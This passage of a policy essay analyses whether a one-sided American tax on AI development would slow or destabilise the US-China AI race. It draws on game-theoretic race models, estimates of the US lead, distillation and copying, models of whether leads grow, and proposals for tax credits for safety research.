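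Tan's remedies fit this reading. One is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit. Only the state that deploys first pays, so the charge doesn't cancel out. If both states faced a charge of twice D, they would wait as long as is best for the world as a whole. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit that large for a global disaster, but a smaller one would still delay deployment.

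Suppose only one state imposes such a charge, worth 5 in the earlier example. That state now prefers going first only when the prize reaches 2.5, rather than 1.25. The untaxed rival still wants to win, but it no longer has to hurry. Tan argues that a state will again consider whether deployment is worthwhile in itself if it can verify that its opponent cannot deploy for a long time. By the same reasoning, the rival could wait until the prize was worth nearly 2.5, and both states would benefit from any safety research done in the meantime.

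However, the taxing state would almost certainly come second, and the reprieve might not last. Tan warns that a lagging state may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence if it sees its rival about to deploy. It might also decide that dominance is worth forfeiting a deposit.

### How far a tax resembles a stop

*Racing to Ruin* models stopping as complete, permanent and, in the most favourable case, immediately visible. By default, a tax on developers has none of these properties.

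The argument that a tax would lead the rival to stop is incomplete because taxed developers keep working, while the proof that the rival would stop assumes its competitor has stopped too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side gains at least as much from further progress when the other's technology is more advanced, so a competitor that keeps advancing, even slowly, can give the rival a reason to go further. Gan's calibrated estimates also suggest that a tax of ordinary size would delay a developer by only a month or two.

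A rival would learn of a new tax law sooner than of a pause in a secret laboratory, but it still wouldn't know how much the tax had slowed the developers. The developers might find more efficient methods or receive a subsidy from another part of the government, and a military project might pay no tax. The rival might reasonably conclude that nothing important had changed.

Tax receipts could in principle help here. If a government published how much compute its developers had paid tax on, its rival would have a rough measure of their activity. But the rival would have to trust the figures, and they wouldn't cover exempt projects.

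Each side most needs to see the progress that the other has not yet released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines a fixed delay between developing a system internally and deploying it publicly. When the danger is moderate, developers can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, because otherwise one could build a lasting lead before anyone notices. If the danger is constant and as strong as in the paper's main example, the limit is about 0.6 of the model's time units. In that time, a racing developer could more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. When the danger is high enough, developers can sustain pacing with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

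A government can also repeal a tax, and often will want to. In the simple contest, the weaker state gained from a 50 percent tax because its rival reduced its effort in response. Once the rival has committed to less effort, the state can raise its payoff from 0.125 to 0.150 of the prize by unexpectedly dropping the tax. A rival that expects this won't reduce its effort in the first place. The tax therefore works as a puppy-dog ploy only if it is hard to repeal, for example because the government has promised the revenue to voters or written the rate into a treaty.

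When developers can restart after stopping, each side can use the threat of resuming to keep the race going beyond the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that the same threat can also support stopping before the ceiling. In their later paper, two sides can keep to a safe pace because each will race forever if the other abandons it, provided that both prefer pacing to racing and can see what the other is doing.

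A repealable tax could serve the same purpose if its terms depended on what the rival did. A government might announce that the tax will lapse after a year unless the other state has slowed its own developers. The rival then couldn't benefit from the taxing state's restraint indefinitely without restraining its own developers too. The tax would be one-sided only for that year, but the government would need some way to tell whether its rival had slowed down.

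## Which facts about the United States and China decide which model applies?

The models disagree about one-sided taxes largely because they make different assumptions about who is ahead, how much the tax slows the taxed side, how much the laggard copies and how the rival behaves. By late 2026, there was good evidence about who was ahead, fairly good evidence about copying, and much less evidence about how much a tax would slow the taxed side or how the rival would behave.

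### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States leads by about four to nine months on most measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. It relies mainly on the research group Epoch, which found an average lag of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

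The gap also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

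Most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months, and Epoch puts the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

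The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. But a few percentage points on a test can represent many months of work. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

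The gap in compute is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. The Chinese companies also have less money to spend on additional compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

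An American tax would therefore fall on the leader, and several of the models predict that a small handicap on the leader makes the race more dangerous. The size of the lead also matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader seven months ahead can take complete precautions that delay it by up to 14 months, while a leader four months ahead can take them only if the delay is at most eight months.

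### How much would a tax slow American developers?

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much less compute AI developers buy when its price rises, but we can estimate how far a given loss of compute would set them back. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving a country's compute should eventually set it back by a little over three months. Gan's model gives a similar delay of 4.1 months, although Gan started from a scenario about future AI, while IFP started from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past.

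The table applies IFP's rate to three possible elasticities. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means developers keep their budgets fixed. It would be lower if they raised more money to keep up, and higher if investors lost interest.

| Tax on compute | Delay, elasticity 0.5 | Delay, elasticity 1 | Delay, elasticity 2 |
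|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 months | 0.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 25% | 0.5 months | 1.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 100% | 1.6 months | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |

Even if China didn't slow down at all, only a 100 percent tax on very price-sensitive developers would use up most of a seven-month lead. The delay would also build up gradually, because developers would keep the chips they already had.

Developers might make up some of the loss by using compute more efficiently. The closest test of this is export controls, which make advanced chips scarcer for Chinese companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that DeepSeek used restricted chips and a reported $6 million of training to match an OpenAI model, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. But ChinaTalk cites an argument by Epoch's Anson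 Ho that labs with little compute have no particular advantage at finding more efficient methods. Labs with more compute can run more experiments. Efficiency gains therefore may not fully offset the effect of a tax.

### Would the work move abroad?

A tax can also push AI development into another country. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that a tax on data centres' electricity or water could lead companies to move computation offshore to wherever taxes are lowest. In 2025, Anthropic told the US government that energy shortages might similarly force American developers to relocate.

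The risk depends on what the government taxes. Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but a developer can avoid an electricity tax by training its models abroad. A tax on all compute that American developers use, wherever it is, would be harder to avoid, but it would slow them more, and the government would need reliable information about foreign data centres.

A tax on advanced chips at the point of sale would be less one-sided. Chinese labs rent American chips through foreign cloud providers, so they would bear part of the cost if those providers passed it on.

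Taxes on profits or shares work differently because they don't directly raise the price of compute. Developers would slow down only if they had less money to invest or expected too little reward. A profits tax can encourage companies to report their profits in another country, but they could do that without moving any training. (Moving the profits would reduce the revenue without restoring any safety the tax was supposed to buy.)

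American developers would presumably move to a friendly country rather than to China. This would reduce the handicap, which would somewhat weaken both the objection to the tax and the case for using it to slow AI. The United States would also lose some control over how developers guarded their models, and China could steal them more easily if the new location were less secure.

No country seems to have enacted a tax aimed specifically at AI development. The nearest example in Faivre and Cen's survey is a tax on data centres' electricity use that Virginia's lawmakers approved, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. But electricity is only one of a developer's costs, and a developer could build in another state instead.

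Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. These proposals are meant mainly to share out the gains and costs of AI, not to slow it down. A federal tax would have a practical advantage over most other AI rules because the Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

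### If America slows down, does China slow down too?

Part of China's progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Chinese labs can also read American research, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, or buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. Spies may also steal unpublished work from American companies.

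According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months for distillation. In an earlier example of distillation, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

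IFP estimates that distillation halves China's expected lag of 13 months. ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of following together shorten the lag slightly more, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the lag could almost double without distillation. These estimates are uncertain and probably rely on some of the same evidence.

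The United States and China fit Gan's two-country model fairly well, since the laggard there also depends mostly on copying at first. If China has a sixteenth of America's compute and puts half of it into research, its own research would be about a third faster than Gan assumes, but copying would still provide about three quarters of its early progress. In Gan's model, China would need half of America's compute to keep pace without copying, and it seems to have far less.

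ChinaTalk therefore concludes that restricting American labs' compute or research methods would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might shrink the lead even less, because if American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects them to find ways round. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If these defences last, the American lead over China should grow, but a tax on American developers would reduce it faster, because an American slowdown would no longer slow China as much.

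Some Chinese developers want to stop copying anyway. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought copying could help the lab catch up but would make it hard to overtake its rivals. A lab that doesn't copy would be less sensitive to an American tax, though it would still be short of chips.

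### Do leads grow or shrink?

The effect of losing a few months depends on whether a lead tends to disappear or to grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, models this for two economies in which AI can do any work that people can. It follows the leader's advantage in technology (x), in how widely it uses AI (z) and in hardware (h). All three are measured in logarithms, so zero means that the two economies are level. In slightly simplified form, the advantages change each year by

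x′ = φ + λx·x + β·z

z′ = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − (a penalty if AI use outruns hardware)

h′ = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here φ, ξ and ψ represent a temporary head start. Each λ measures how a gap changes by itself, and is negative if the follower tends to catch up, for instance by copying. The other terms are feedbacks. Using AI widely helps improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ, which multiplies the income gap y).

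Once the head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, a lead shrinks only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each close by 20 percent a year by themselves. The product of the two rates is 0.04, so the lead still grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2. If λx is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up its own improvement, the lead always grows.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 races with a wide range of inputs. The gap closed in about a fifth of them, and in about half the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made the leader's technology self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the races. Those races produced 96 percent of the gaps of 100-fold or more.

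The model has no tax, but Sytsma counts differences in regulation among the possible sources of a head start, so we can treat a tax on the leader as a shorter head start. If investment responds quickly, cutting the head start from 24 months to 12 reduces the share of races with a 100-fold gap from 62 to 57 percent and hardly changes the share in which the gap closes. A modest tax would therefore affect how large the lead became more than whether it grew.

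A tax that put the rival ahead would be much more serious. The same feedbacks would then work in the rival's favour, and repealing the tax might not reverse them. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich and then tries to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. A medium-strength effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of cases where the technology was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent of cases where it was. If AI speeds up its own improvement this much, opponents of a one-sided tax have good reason to worry about even a brief loss of the lead.

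(The model assumes that AI works safely and stays under control. It can show what a state might lose by coming second, but not how a tax would affect the risk of disaster.)

Recent AI gaps have closed faster than Sytsma's model allows. At his fastest catch-up rate, a gap would take more than two years to halve, compared with about six and a half months at the copying rate Gan inferred. Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The best American model's advantage there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, equivalent to halving about every five months. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI skills spread faster than most technologies. If the earlier example used Gan's rate, β and ρ would both have to exceed about 0.5, rather than 0.2, before the lead grew.

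The gap can persist even when copying is fast. If the leader keeps discovering things faster than its rival, the gap settles at the size where copying narrows it as fast as new discoveries widen it. This may be why Chinese models have stayed several months behind while improving quickly.

### Is a lead worth protecting?

Abiri calls the willingness to give up safety rules in order to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but says that the sacrifice makes sense only on three assumptions:

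- Extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Getting there first brings more security than the missing rules take away.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites the Chatbot Arena figures and adds that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, that most new large models in 2023 were open-source, and that researchers move between companies and countries. He concludes that a country would accept permanent risks for an advantage lasting only months.

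Supporters of racing draw the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." A short lead gives the United States less to lose, but a smaller handicap would be enough to erase it. Which side is right depends on whether being a few months ahead at the decisive moment would be enough to decide the race, and the Arena figures don't show that.

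Abiri's case against the second assumption is also weaker for a tax than for regulation. He argues that good rules can reduce uncertainty and even encourage innovation, and much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. A rule that tells developers what they are liable for might well save them time. A tax on compute has no such benefit unless the government designs it around safety. If the tax is meant to slow AI development, it fails unless it slows developers.

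Other scholars reject the idea of an AI race. Abiri cites Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, among others, but notes that even critics accept that a perceived race affects policy. A rival that believes in the race may, whether or not there is a finish line, respond to a tax much as the models predict.

### How careful is China, and what does it respond to?

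China has binding AI rules, but it has relaxed some of them to help its developers. A draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering a service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict controls on political content. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

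This suggests that competition makes China less careful, as many of the models assume, but it doesn't show that China would become more careful if an American tax reduced the pressure. The government might tighten its rules once it felt safer, or it might see a chance to take the lead and loosen them further. Abiri warns that Beijing's internal discussions are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its motives from speeches and successive versions of its rules. In an April 2025 speech, for example, President Xi warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" and also urged officials to master advanced chips.

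Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Anthropic has complained that they release highly capable models without safeguards against misuse. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and safeguards against misuse are only part of what counts as care in the race models. A company could neglect them and still take great precautions against losing control of its AI, or do the reverse. Nobody has measured the difference in disaster risk that the objection depends on.

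Chinese developers respond to American progress. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after a major American release. It cites a source who said that without ChatGPT's launch in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. In the simple contest over effort, a laggard tries less hard as the leader pulls away. In this case, the leader's success instead gave the laggard a reason to enter the race and showed it what to build.

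If that pattern holds in reverse, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers by giving them less to copy and fewer successes to chase. It wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. The models in which a rival takes more care once it is less threatened depend on a choice that the available evidence doesn't show China making.

Formal limits on both countries would avoid the problem, but neither government has shown much enthusiasm for them. Abiri wrote in 2025 that Washington opposed strict international caps because it believed authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and that Beijing opposed any framework that might contain China's progress.

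### A tax policy that avoids the handicap

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that many policymakers will reject anything that seems to hold back only American firms. They propose using the tax system to make safety cheaper rather than AI development more expensive. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and consumers would get incentives to buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

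Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a credit for safety research would lower the price of compute for safety but not for performance, so a developer could buy more safety without losing speed. The credit resembles the restricted subsidy that worked better than cheap compute in Jensen's later research.

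Unlike a tax, a credit costs the government money and gives developers an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research. It could also speed up the race, because a developer that would have done the same safety work anyway could spend the savings on capability. Taking benefits back from unsafe developers would help with this, but only if the government could tell which ones were unsafe.
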